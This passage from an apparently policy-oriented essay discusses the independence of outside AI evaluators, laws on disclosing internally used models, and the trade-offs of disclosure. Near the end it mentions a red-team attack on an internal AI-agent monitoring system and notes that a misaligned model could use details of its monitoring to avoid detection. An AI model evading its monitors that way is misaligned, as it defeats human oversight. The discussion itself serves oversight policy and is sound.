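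Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate and gives each of them different terms. The companies also choose their evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood acknowledged that their fear of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report, although they stood by its findings.

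Some safeguards can limit evaluators' dependence on developers. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR keeps the embedded team's work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter demanding that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. None of this gives an evaluator a right to stay if a company withdraws its invitation.

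Companies have also discussed stopping evaluators from working inside two developers at once. That would reduce the risk of leaks but make it harder for any one team to compare unreleased models. The podcast ChinaTalk discussed the topic in September, and its summary refers to METR's "monopoly on trust" and argues that nothing will last without legislation.

Outside evaluators may also have too much material to read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Evaluators can use AI to read more, but its analysis may be unreliable. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, said that the AI agents they relied on heavily often produced analyses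 that were wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Answering a narrow question, such as when staff first used a model, requires far fewer documents than a complete audit.

The White House accord of 29 September supports outside evaluation but settles few of these disputes. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. This may well be true, because the accord calls for much less than employee-like access.

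### What the law requires

Three sets of rules require some information about models that developers use only internally. The table summarises Kwon and Casper's comparison of these rules as they stood in January 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Covered, but the law does not define "extensively" | Covered, with the same undefined term | Probably covered, unless solely for scientific research |
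| Updates | Quarterly summaries of internal use | Quarterly summaries of internal use | New assessment when capabilities change materially |
| Information for regulators | Confidential risk summaries | Confidential risk summaries | A general safety framework, then a detailed report when the model goes on the market |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report throughout the model's life |

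California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report problems, but New York's RAISE Act does not. New York requires developers to register, while California does not. Registration helps officials find the companies but not their unreleased models. Neither state has a way to verify developers' reports independently.

A quarterly report can easily arrive too late to help predict a deployment. Suppose Heron's developer files reports at the end of February and the end of May. Pretraining ends on 1 March, partners get access on 4 May and paying customers get it on 22 May. The first report that mentions Heron arrives after the model is on sale, and the public still cannot read that report.

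The European rules are more detailed but have a similar timing problem. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code of Practice calls for a description of how a developer has used the model internally, including to build other models. But this description belongs in a detailed report due when the model goes on the market, which is too late to help a forecaster estimate the release date. Developers also decide for themselves which changes are "material" and therefore require a new assessment.

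Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers internal deployment, partly because one provision excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. A developer could therefore describe months of internal use as testing, and a regulator would need access logs to show that staff had used the model for ordinary work.

Besides unclear coverage, Kwon and Casper find that the laws assume a model stays the same between reports and that regulators depend on companies to learn which systems exist. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let officials request code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate. By contrast, American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

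### What developers could disclose, and at what cost

Stix and colleagues suggested in 2025 that outside bodies should oversee internal deployment, but left open exactly what companies should tell them. Charnock and colleagues supply much of that detail, calling for developers to disclose information about internal models' capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance. The most useful items for estimating a release date would be the model's benchmark scores, its relation to public models, roughly how many employees can use it, and what share of the company's internal inference compute goes to internal models.

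If the share of computing rose from 10% to 60% in a quarter, outsiders could infer that staff had probably switched to a new model, but not whether the company meant to sell it. The proposed disclosures are about risk, so they leave out launch plans and the machines reserved for customers. A regulator interested in release dates would have to ask for both separately.

Charnock and colleagues suggest new benchmark results after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Anthropic's June proposal would require a risk report only every six months, which is longer than Heron took to get from pretraining to the consumer app. Amodei's November outline would add an earlier check, a mandatory risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Officials would then know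 about a model before any of these periods began.

The main argument against wide disclosure is that it helps rivals. A report that links an internal model to a new pretraining run could reveal the run long before release. If the report also showed a large shift of computing power towards AI research, competitors might speed up their own research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for the government and the public to see more of how companies automate AI research, but it also warns against policies that put more cautious developers and countries at a disadvantage. A rule that applied only to companies willing to cooperate could put those companies at a disadvantage.

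OpenAI published its pretraining losses, which is evidence that at least some secrets are worth sharing. Companies normally guard such figures closely, as Hindustan Times reported, and OpenAI acknowledged that publishing them would give competitors a clearer view of its position. Calvin argues that the figures cannot be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish them. But OpenAI chose when to publish and which figures to include. A smaller developer might lose more from a rule that made it reveal the same information halfway through a project.

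Security is a stronger reason to keep some details private. METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could fix them because he had access, but publishing a full description before then would have helped attackers. A misaligned model might also use a detailed account of its monitoring to avoid detection.

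Charnock and colleagues think most of these drawbacks are manageable if the public gets summaries and trusted evaluators or regulators get the details under confidentiality agreements. Developers could also publish information about model families after a short delay, though its usefulness to forecasters would depend on the length of the delay. If Heron's developer had to reveal the model 90 days after pretraining ended, the public would learn about it on 30 May, eight days after paying customers got access. The same rule would be much more useful for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which has been in use inside the company for months.
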